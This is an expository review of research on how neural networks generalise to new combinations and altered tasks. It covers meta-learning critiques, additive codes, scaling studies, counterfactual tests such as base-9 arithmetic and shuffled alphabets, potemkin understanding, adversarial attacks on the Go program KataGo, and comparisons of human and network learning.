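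In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) kept the three operations that Lake and Baroni had tested people on, but generated 100 new questions. The network always answered 51 of them correctly, however the words were assigned to colours, and never answered 25 of them correctly. For example, it often failed on "blue surround red after red thrice", where "surround" works like "blicket" and "after" like "kiki". The correct answer is red, red, red, blue, red, blue. It had succeeded with "red surround red after red thrice", but that question is easier because the answer is six red discs even if the operations are applied in the wrong order.

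The network's accuracy also depended on colour, although a rule should work equally well for any colour. On questions of the first form, the network was right 62% of the time when the new word (red in the example) stood for green and only 16% when it stood for yellow. Shuffling the order of the examples, as Lake suggested, raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also varied how many times an operation repeated a disc. The training languages included operations that produced two to eight discs. The network couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even to output it just once. When the researchers trained new networks without any operations that produced four discs, these networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although their training included operations that produced three and five.

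In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of the network, which scored 95.2% on the standard test. Its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% as questions lengthened from two words to eight, even though eight was within the range used in training. Questions of two to four words made up 69.3% of the training questions, so the network did best on the lengths most common in training. In some cases it answered both parts of a question correctly but failed when it had to combine them. Doubling the width of its layers from 128 to 256 units raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, so the failures were not simply due to the network being too small.

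More examples could even make the network worse. Willkomm and colleagues trained one version with 15 examples per language, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they increased the examples in the test from 25 to 40. The longer input may have caused this, but a person would be unlikely to get worse at applying a rule after seeing more examples of it.

Irie and Lake (2024) defend the method in general terms in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, arguing that networks fail tests like SCAN because ordinary training neither rewards the desired skill nor provides practice in it. On this view, a network that has never practised nine repetitions shouldn't be expected to manage them. Lake and Baroni had already written in 2023 that their method doesn't automatically handle forms of generalisation the network hasn't practised. The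 two sides therefore agree on much of what the network does, and differ mainly over whether to call it systematic. The failure with four repetitions is harder to defend, because the network had practised with both fewer and more.

These criticisms show that the network differs from an ideal rule-follower, but not necessarily from people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would pass their new tests, but they didn't test anyone. People got almost a fifth of Lake and Baroni's original questions wrong.

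### Nineteen quantities instead of a hundred

The miniature languages differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell from them how much training a network needs. Pictures with two attributes, such as shape and colour, allow a more exact answer. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, start from the ideal case of an additive code, in which the network represents a picture as a shape part plus a colour part.

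As a simplified example, let each part be a single number, with circle = 2, square = 5, red = 1 and blue = 4. The codes are then:

- red circle: 2 + 1 = 3
- blue circle: 2 + 4 = 6
- red square: 5 + 1 = 6

Someone who knows only these three totals, and not the separate parts, can still work out the code for a blue square. Going from the red circle to the blue one adds 3, so going from the red square to the blue one must also add 3:

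blue square = red square + blue circle − red circle = 6 + 6 − 3 = 9

Ten shapes and ten colours give 100 combinations from only 20 parts. Adding 1 to every shape part and subtracting 1 from every colour part leaves all 100 totals unchanged, so a learner has to determine only 19 independent quantities. In a real network, each part is a list of numbers, and the same arithmetic applies to every position in the list.

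Whether a set of observed combinations is sufficient depends on how they connect. Imagine a dot for each shape and each colour, with a line between a shape and a colour if the training pictures include that combination. If one can get from any dot to any other by following the lines, the observed codes determine all the rest. To find the code for a blue square, one follows a path from "square" to "blue", alternately adding and subtracting the codes on the way. In the example, the path runs from square to red, from red to circle and from circle to blue. Joining 20 dots takes at least 19 lines, but a much larger number can fail if the lines are in the wrong places:

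| Combinations in the training data | Number | Do they determine the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| One shape in every colour, and every shape in one colour | 19 | Yes |
| Each shape in two colours, linked in a single ring | 20 | Yes |
| Five shapes in five colours, and the other five shapes in the other five colours | 50 | No |
| Nine shapes in every colour, and the tenth shape never | 90 | No |

With two separate groups of five, the learner knows how the colours differ within each group but cannot compare one group with the other. A single picture linking the groups would make that comparison possible.

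Uselis and colleagues prove that the ring is enough for a network with additive codes to recognise every new combination after seeing each shape and each colour in only two combinations. Their proof treats the ring's 20 equations as independent, but one follows from the others. This doesn't affect the result, because they also require the shape parts to average zero, and likewise the colour parts, which fixes the values that the equations leave undetermined.

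The proof also requires the codes to vary in enough independent directions to keep shapes and colours separate. For ten shapes and ten colours, the number needed is again 19. The example with single numbers fails this condition because the blue circle and the red square both have the code 6, which makes them indistinguishable.

### More pictures or more combinations?

The proof assumes that the network already has additive codes. To find out when training produces them, Uselis and colleagues trained a standard image network from scratch, varying the number of pictures, the number of shapes and colours, and the share of combinations it saw. The clearest comparison comes from coloured handwritten digits. After training on 60,000 pictures that showed each digit in four of the ten colours, the network averaged 66.0% on new combinations. It averaged 95.1% when the same number of pictures showed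 each digit in eight colours.

Quadrupling the number of pictures of the same combinations helped very little. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. However, this experiment used three values of each attribute and showed each in only one combination. If every circle is red and every square is blue, a network can identify shapes by colour alone, and no number of such pictures will reveal the mistake. A fairer test used photographs of objects and showed each value in two combinations out of three. Extra pictures of the same combinations didn't help there either.

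The networks' codes changed along with their accuracy. The researchers describe three stages:

- With fewer than about 10% of combinations in training, the networks relied on shortcuts and did no better than chance on new combinations.
- At moderate coverage, shape and colour became easy to read from the codes, but the codes were not yet additive. Accuracy on new combinations reached 60–80%.
- Above about 75%, the codes became close to additive, and accuracy exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

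The middle stage shows why finding a concept inside a network doesn't prove that the network can reuse it. A classifier trained on every combination could read the shape accurately, but one trained on only some combinations often failed on the rest. These results are somewhat optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used the test results to choose when to stop training.

Using more shapes and colours helped as well, even when each still appeared in the same number of combinations. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar effect in robots that learned to follow commands. After learning a third of the possible commands, robots succeeded on 85.1% of the rest when the vocabulary had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but on 29% when it had four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. The larger vocabulary also provided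 more training commands, 60 instead of 16, so this experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### When scaling works

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that simply increasing data and network size is enough. They studied artificial tasks built from reusable modules. In their main experiments, each module is a table of weights, Θ, and a task adds up several of these tables, each multiplied by a strength, z:

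task weights = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + z₃Θ₃

The active modules add up to a small network that turns inputs into outputs. A second network, the learner, receives an input and a description of the active modules, and must produce the same output. The learner is a plain layered network with no special mechanism for combining modules. Sixteen modules form 560 different sets of three, not counting differences in strength.

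The learner began to succeed on tasks it had never seen as the researchers increased the number of different tasks in training. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Larger learners also did better if they had enough training tasks. It made little difference whether the description listed the modules directly, named them in a sentence or gave examples of the task's inputs and outputs, although some descriptions required a larger network.

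Redhardt and colleagues also proved that the number of units needed for a general solution grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task requires a network that grows with the number of combinations. If training favours simple solutions, it should favour the general one more strongly as the number of modules grows, but they did not prove that training will find it.

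Scaling worked only when every module appeared in training and no group of modules appeared only among themselves. The second requirement also applies to shapes and colours, where a learner cannot compare separate groups. Generalisation was also worse when some modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

These findings don't conflict with those of Uselis and colleagues. When Redhardt and colleagues scaled up the data, they added new combinations, which Uselis and colleagues call diversity and coverage. Neither study shows that repeating the same combinations teaches a network to form new ones.

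The image networks needed to train on most of the possible combinations, while Redhardt and colleagues' learners could succeed with a small fraction. This may be partly because a small fraction of a huge set can still be a large number. For example, 1% of a million tasks is 10,000. The learners also received a description of each task, whereas the image networks had to discover from pixels that shape and colour are separate.

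### What pretrained models can do

The training data for large models contains a vast number of combinations, but its coverage is uneven. Uselis and colleagues found that most adjective-noun pairings were missing from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple", for instance, occurred rarely or never.

They then tested CLIP and another pretrained network, DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions. They calculated the shape and colour parts as in the proof, using two combinations per value, and then used these parts to classify new combinations. On every dataset, at least one model identified one of the attributes with over 90% accuracy, but no model was perfect on both. CLIP was better with colours and DINOv2 with shapes, so their codes seem to be additive for some attributes and not for others.

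Pretraining did not remove the need for varied examples. On a set of abstract coloured shapes, a small classifier that used DINOv2's codes scored 70% on new combinations after training on a quarter of all combinations, and 95% after training on 93% of them. With CLIP's codes, it scored 64% and 84%.

Redhardt and colleagues asked four image generators for pictures such as a panda with melons for eyes, wearing a Hawaiian shirt. A vision-language model judged whether each picture was correct. The researchers also measured how easily they could read the requested parts (the animal, the food and the clothing) from the generator's internal activity. The generators succeeded more often on the types of request whose parts were easier to read, and differences in readability accounted for 49–76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator. Some requests may simply be harder, though, which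 could lower both measures.

Whether larger language models do better has depended on how people use them. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues had models translate sentences into formal representations. When they trained the models further on the task, larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. Larger models did do better when the researchers only gave examples in the prompt, but still not as well as smaller models with further training. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's miniature languages.

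None of these scores comes from the leading models of 2026, and the recent criticism of meta-learning concerns a network with only 1.4 million weights. There are reasons to expect better results from current models. Yang and colleagues found that parts of large language models handle patterns such as A, B, A as if using variables. Woydt and colleagues attributed some of the meta-learned network's errors to the fact that it must answer in a single step, without checking a rule against the examples. They regard models trained to reason step by step as an important advance.

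SCAN can no longer show whether a language model recombines familiar parts. It has been public for years, and "jump twice" is unlikely to be a new combination for a model trained on much of the internet. A useful test today would need invented words, operations that are rare in ordinary text and, ideally, a record of the model's training data.

### How data and representations work together

Uselis and colleagues changed which combinations the networks saw, and this changed both the codes and the accuracy on new combinations. It is less certain that the change in codes caused the change in accuracy. The proof shows that additive codes make generalisation possible, and the networks with the most additive codes generalised best, but the researchers did not change the codes while keeping the data fixed.

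In some experiments, Redhardt and colleagues gave the learner a description that already listed each module separately, so it started with an ideal representation of the task. Some learners still failed on new combinations, and in their deeper layers the information about the modules became hard to read. A good representation at the input is therefore not enough if the network mixes up the parts before it uses them.

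SCAN shows the same interaction between data and representation. If a network encoded each command as a part for the verb plus a part for the other words, it could work out "jump twice" from "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", all of which were in its training data. Those data were enough for a learner with that kind of code, but not for the networks that Lake and Baroni trained. Training on more combinations fixed the failure, as the scale thesis predicts, but a better code would have made most of those combinations unnecessary, as the representation thesis predicts.

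The advantage of a suitable code grows quickly with the number of attributes. Three attributes with ten values each form 1,000 combinations, but an additive code has only 28 independent quantities. With ten such attributes, there are ten billion combinations and only 91 quantities. No dataset can include most of the ten billion, so scaling can close the gap only if a small share of them leads the network to a better representation, with reusable parts.

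This still doesn't explain why people appear to need fewer examples. An adult who sees a new shape in red can picture it in blue, but has spent years looking at coloured objects, while the image networks started from random weights. Lake and Baroni note that children aren't born with an adult's ability to combine words, and may improve through practice as their network did. For a ten-by-ten grid, a learner that already had additive codes would need about 20 combinations, while the image networks needed roughly 75 to develop such codes. People may need closer to 20 because of inborn knowledge, earlier practice or a better way of learning, but these tests can't be used to distinguish between those explanations.

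## Tests on altered versions of familiar tasks

Tests of recombination work best when researchers control the training data, which outsiders can't do for most large models. Researchers can instead take a task that a model already does well and change its appearance or one of its rules. The altered task is still much the same to a person. A model should lose little accuracy if it relies on the concept behind the task, and more if it relies on features of the usual version.

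### Shape and texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) report the best-known experiment of this kind with images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used software to repaint pictures of one object in the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right answer.

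When people picked either the shape or the texture, they picked the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, did so 22.1% of the time, and three other networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. The researchers used only objects and textures that all four networks recognised when shown them separately, so the networks could have picked either the shape or the texture.

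A network can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture, without learning much about shape. One network in the study could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five predictions still included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under every kind of distortion they tried except blur, including noise and changes in contrast, although it had not been trained on any of them.

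These results support part of the representation thesis, because the network that relied on the more human feature generalised better. But the researchers changed only the pictures and kept the same network design and training method. The network's preference became more human once the data stopped rewarding the shortcut, as we would expect if the coverage of the training data explains how networks generalise. The repainted pictures also varied more in colour and surface, which may have made the network more robust whether or not it relied on shape.

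### Larger image collections

ImageNet-C was a standard test of robustness for several years. It adds blur, noise, simulated weather and compression faults to ImageNet photographs. Networks trained only on ImageNet often did badly on it, but models trained on hundreds of millions of web images, such as CLIP, did much better. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) suggests this may be because the web has many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so the test was no longer out-of-distribution for these models.

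The same doubt applies to tests that use drawings, paintings or sculptures. Li and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan's team showing that the LAION-400M collection already contains images in these supposedly new styles. The team also retrained CLIP after removing the images most similar to the test pictures. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches between training and test images can't explain most of the improvement. In a later study, the team removed whole styles and found that a significant part of CLIP's accuracy on a style had depended on seeing other examples of it. Large collections therefore seem to help both by covering the test styles and by teaching features that transfer to other images.

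Li and colleagues tried to restore the original purpose of ImageNet-C by inventing six distortions that are rare on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of unrelated small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, shift strips of it sideways like a digital glitch, or brighten and darken it in a chequerboard pattern. The new pictures were about 70 from LAION on a common measure of distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

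One study tested 58 vision models and 19 people on pictures distorted in six ways. The people had 2.5 seconds to view each picture and chose from 16 categories. Overall, the best models equalled or beat the best people. They were well ahead on stickers, shapes and chequerboards. People and models were close on the other three distortions, though people did better than every model on the most severe vertical lines. In similar experiments in 2018, people were far ahead.

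The comparison is between the best of many models and the best of a few people, so a typical model may still do worse than a typical person. Training one large model on pictures with the new distortions raised its accuracy on vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. This suggests that the pictures contained enough information, but the model had not learned to use it before that training.

If better concepts had closed the gap, one might expect the models to make more human mistakes. Li and colleagues checked this with a measure called error consistency:

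κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a person and a model are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. If they instead agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A κ of 1 would mean they failed on exactly the same pictures.

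The models' error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, as it had for older and weaker models. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models reach human accuracy in a different way from people, probably in part by using clues in the background. This counts against the idea that a network needs human-like representations to cope with unfamiliar distortions. The models' representations could still have improved in some other way, because error consistency compares only mistakes and the task required only broad labels.

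### Adding in base 9

Researchers can change the rules of a task for a language model by describing new ones in the prompt. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, including addition in different number bases. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so a column carries over when it reaches nine instead of ten. In 27 + 35, the 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Writing 3 and carrying 1 gives 63, whereas ordinary addition gives 62.

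They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, 1,000 two-digit sums in each base and told it to think step by step. To make sure that it had understood the instructions, they also asked it to name the next number after a given one. Its accuracy was:

| Base | Naming the next number | Adding, no worked examples | Adding, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
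| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, so misunderstanding the instructions explains only a small part of its trouble with adding. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses, even though 9 and 11 are closer to ten. This suggests that its performance depended on how well its training data covered each base.

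The results with worked examples complicate this explanation. One example raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3% without changing its weights. A single sum can't teach addition to a learner that knows nothing about it, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the method. In base 9, one example raised accuracy only to 48.1%, and the gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example.

GPT-4 had similar trouble with chess. When Wu and colleagues swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. It still answered correctly whenever they asked where those pieces now started, so knowing a new rule and applying it over several moves are evidently different abilities.

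OpenAI's o1 was an early example of newer models that reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 did far better than its predecessors on many tests but kept the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and attributes that pattern to training on next-word prediction.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models, with between 1.5 billion and 120 billion weights, on arithmetic in bases 7 and 10. The problems used numbers of one to ten digits, and the models had 32 attempts at each. They solved every base 10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of base 7 multiplication problems remained unsolved.

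The repeated attempts help to separate a missing ability from an unreliable one. If a model has the same probability p of solving each problem on any attempt, the probability that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)³²

The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt, and 98% within 32 attempts. If it had an independent 8% chance on every attempt at every problem, it would solve 93% within 32. The model therefore seems to have had a small chance of solving almost every problem, as it would if it used an error-prone method. Guessing wouldn't produce this result, because such a sum has nearly 600 possible answers.

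When the same model tried to multiply numbers of seven or more digits in base 7, none of its 32 attempts succeeded. It may have lacked a method, or the calculation may have had too many steps for it to finish without an error. On problems where at least one of the 32 attempts was right, a user would still have to identify the right answer.

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, improved small reasoning models' performance on sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7 (which is 12) by making them begin their reasoning with a word such as "Okay". The models then checked and revised their work more often, and did up to 60% better. Such a word contains no information about base 7, so the models must have failed to use a method they already had. On easy factual questions, such as naming a capital city, the extra checking made them worse.

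None of these studies shows how the strongest models of 2026 add in base 9. GPT-4's 38.6% dates from 2023, and the later tests in base 7 used open models much smaller than the leading ones. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, recognised a disguised request to add 34,825 and 6,071 but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. The paper describes this as a single data point.

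### Shuffled alphabets

In a letter-string puzzle, the solver has to work out how one string changed and apply the same change to another. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" becomes "i j k m". *Response* (2023), a critique of earlier claims about GPT-3's skill with analogies, gave GPT-3 and people similar puzzles after shuffling the alphabet, which now began

x y l k w b f z t n

In this alphabet, if "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" becomes "b f z n". Some puzzles also required moving two places instead of one.

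GPT-3, and later GPT-4, did worse with shuffled alphabets than with the usual one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested people and several GPT models on various altered alphabets, and also asked the models which letter came next or before in each alphabet. The models' answers were generally right, so they could interpret "next" correctly.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) suggests that counting was the real obstacle in puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. A model can recall that m follows l in the usual alphabet, but in a shuffled one it has to find a letter's position and count along from there, and language models were known to be bad at counting. GPT-4 solved the shuffled puzzles about as well as people when it could write and run a short program to do the counting,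 and did significantly worse when it couldn't.

The program did part of the task, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles alone. But GPT-4 had to work out the rule to write a suitable program, and being able to count wouldn't have helped a model that couldn't identify what had changed between the first two strings. The failures are therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4 understood analogy. The results are also old, and reasoning models can write out positions one by one without running code.

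*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) lists counting the characters in a word among the simple problems that advanced models still got wrong. Language models usually receive text in chunks of several letters, so this failure may come from the way text is split rather than from a poor concept of number.

### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then made 50 versions of each. This produced 50 tests of 100 problems that require the same steps as the originals.

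Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range of scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The most likely explanation for the lower scores is that some of the original problems were in the training data. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, had a negligible drop.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much a model's score varied from one version of the test to another. For Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, the best and worst of the 50 scores were more than 12 percentage points apart. But a solver who understands every problem and slips at random on 15% of them would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points on a test of 100 problems, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 16 points. The variation is therefore weaker evidence of poor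 understanding than it seems.

In their other test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For example, a problem might say that a baker sold 12 rolls in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, and that 4 of the rolls had seeds. The total is still 27, but a careless solver might subtract the 4. Such clauses lowered scores by up to 65%, even when the prompt included worked examples with similar distractions. They concluded that the models were imitating steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

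School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a pupil might also assume that every number matters. Such a test needs to measure how many people are misled by the same clauses, and to use only clauses that nobody could reasonably take as changing the question.

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues test for the opposite mistake. They subtly change the conditions of elementary problems so that the answer changes, then check whether models still recite the solution to the familiar version. A model that has learned to ignore odd details may pass Mirzadeh and colleagues' test but fail this one, so the two tests together are more informative than either alone.

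### Newer tests with changed facts and rules

More recent studies suggest that stronger models still have trouble when the prompt contradicts what they have learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models with extra training for reasoning often ignored a new rule in the question and used the one they had memorised.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compares answers to the same questions about original and altered databases. When GPT-5.4-Mini only had to look up a fact, it did equally well with both. When it had to combine tables, its score was 10.13 points lower on the altered version, and on the hardest questions its score fell from 77.03% to 58.11%. The model could therefore read the altered facts but used them less reliably as the reasoning grew longer.

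Two causes could produce this pattern. The model's existing knowledge might lower its score on the altered database by intruding when the model loses track of what the table contains. Alternatively, that knowledge might raise its score on the original database, because a model that makes a mistake with the table can still recall the right fact. In that case, the original score would overstate how well the model reads tables, and the altered score would measure it accurately. Researchers could separate the two causes by also asking about invented companies and people, since the model has no knowledge of these that could help or interfere.

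*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests six leading models on open-ended questions about the consequences of a changed world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable laws determine what follows. Open-ended questions like these are closer to everyday imagination than base-9 arithmetic is, but they have no single right answer, so the scores depend on what the graders expected.

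### Defining a concept and using it

A person who can explain a concept can usually apply it, and exams rely on this. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the same inference fails for language models. They observe that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will give the wrong definition and write poems with the same fault. A few questions are enough to reveal such a misunderstanding.

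Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions about a concept a keystone if a person who answers them all correctly can't have any of the usual human misunderstandings of it. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

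Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce its own examples and edit others. On average, 40% of the examples the models produced and 40% of their edits were wrong.

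Mancoridis and colleagues report an average "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for judging examples, which means the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time. Guessing is right half the time on such questions, so they doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing.

The argument holds only if people who know a concept's definition can also do these tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues looked through the models' failures and judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't give people the same questions. Some questions were probably hard, such as those about whether posts from an online forum showed particular psychological biases, which the researchers relied on behavioural scientists to judge. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but still miss it in someone's account of a family quarrel.

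Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models contradict themselves. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini about 1.5% of the time. This difference suggests that such contradictions are not a permanent feature of language models.

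However, o3-mini did much worse on a broader test in which models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. About a third of its grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat every disagreement as a failure to understand the concept, so simple slips count as failures too. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they would be third cousins, but disagreed with that answer when shown it again. A person who knows what a third cousin is could make the same mistake by losing count of the generations.

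Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. This would be a kind of fracture, with one part of the network storing the definition and another applying it. Such a split can occur, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of addition but used a different one to add. But we can't locate the split from contradictory answers alone. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores may not be typical of current models.

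### Rings of stones in Go

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Programs have been stronger than any human player for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training a second program to beat one of the best, KataGo, by exploiting its mistakes. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounds it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, although an amateur could see the danger.

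One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo and does not depend on moves that only a machine could find.

Letting KataGo explore more possible continuations before each move didn't remove the weakness. The attack still worked when KataGo used as many as ten million "visits" per move, a measure of how much it explores. By contrast, small reasoning models could often correct their mistakes in base 7 by checking their work.

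KataGo's developers tried to repair the program by adding positions from the attacks to its training, which made the attack harder but didn't eliminate it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks. Another attacker then used a larger, oblong ring to win 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

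Among the altered tasks, these results are the best evidence for a faulty concept. Whether a group is in danger depends on the empty points next to it, not on the shape of the ring. A program with a general concept of a surrounded group should recognise any ring, but KataGo's extra training protected it against some rings better than others. KataGo may judge a group's safety from patterns that are reliable in ordinary games but misleading for rings.

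Gaps in the training data are also part of the explanation. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and two strong players have little reason to build large rings. But these gaps don't seem to explain everything, because the extra training included such positions, and a person who had lost to one ring would probably recognise a longer one.

The comparison with humans is uneven because nobody can train an attacker on millions of games against the same person. People might also have blind spots that an equally thorough search would find. KataGo's failure alone doesn't show how the program represents the stones. The 2022 study also compared the program's internal activity for rings and for other groups. The next step would be to find the activity that marks a group as safe, change it for a ring and see whether KataGo defends the ring.

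### When people do worse too

People who understand alphabetical order can still struggle to recite the alphabet backwards, because they have practised it in only one direction. A model's lower score on an altered task might likewise reflect less training on that version rather than a missing concept.

Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse in base 9 if they had to hurry, but expect that people have the competence to adapt to new rules and would perform well given enough time. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A proper test would give people and models the same instructions, examples and chance to revise, and then compare how much each group's score falls. If both fell by 20 points, the drop would not be evidence of anything specific to machines.

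*The Table Says Otherwise* points out that a model that already fails the original questions can show a smaller drop on the altered ones than a strong model, because its score has little room to fall. A small drop is good evidence of a general ability only if the original score was high.

A model's explanation is unreliable evidence of why it failed. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell says that writing out reasoning makes models more accurate, but the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside them.

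The changes that restore the score are more informative. Worked examples greatly improved GPT-4's addition, running code solved its counting problem, and extra checking helped small models in base 7. None of these changed the weights, so the failures can't show that the models lacked the relevant concepts altogether. KataGo's failure persisted with both more search and more training, so a faulty concept is a more likely cause.

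However, a model's score can recover while its representation stays faulty. When language models confused morality with grammar, reasoning step by step largely corrected their ratings, but the overlap in their weights remained. The extra steps in base 7 might likewise help a model work around a poor representation of number, so even a full recovery wouldn't prove its concept was sound.

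## How people and networks learn something new

KataGo still had trouble with new rings of stones after extra training, which suggests that people and networks may differ in how they learn a concept as well as in the concept they end up with. Tests of networks that have already been trained can't show a difference in learning, so some researchers give people and networks the same new material and compare their progress.

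### Thirty-six pictures of unfamiliar objects

In *Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) used pictures of objects that neither people nor networks could have seen before. They generated 3D shapes on a computer by imitating how embryos grow and species evolve. Shapes with the same ancestor formed a category, so members of a category resembled each other without all sharing one defining feature.

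Twelve people learned three of these categories from 36 pictures. They saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, chose a category and found out whether they were right. After each of six rounds of 36 pictures, they sorted 51 new pictures without feedback. Six networks followed the same schedule. The researchers chose networks already trained on ImageNet photographs to partly match what adults know about objects.

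| Learners | Training pictures, last round | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Three older networks | 92.6% | 75.8% |
| Three newer networks | 95.7% | 82.6% |

People's scores on new pictures come from their last round and networks' scores from their best round, which slightly favours the networks. Even so, people did not clearly learn more than networks from 36 pictures.

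People and networks did differ in what Huber and colleagues call the generalisation lag, the average difference between accuracy on training pictures and on new ones over the rounds in which a learner was making progress. The lag was 0.2 percentage points for people and between 6.3 and 23.1 for the networks. The networks first learned features that worked for the training pictures and only later improved on new ones, a milder version of grokking. People improved on both at the same time. Neither larger networks nor those with better ImageNet scores had a consistently smaller lag.

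The lag compares a learner's training score with its test score on new pictures from the same three categories, so it is not the generalisation gap between people and machines. EfficientNet had the largest lag, but the newer networks as a group did better on new pictures than people. A learner that is bad at remembering individual pictures will also have a small lag, so the result may show only that people memorise less.

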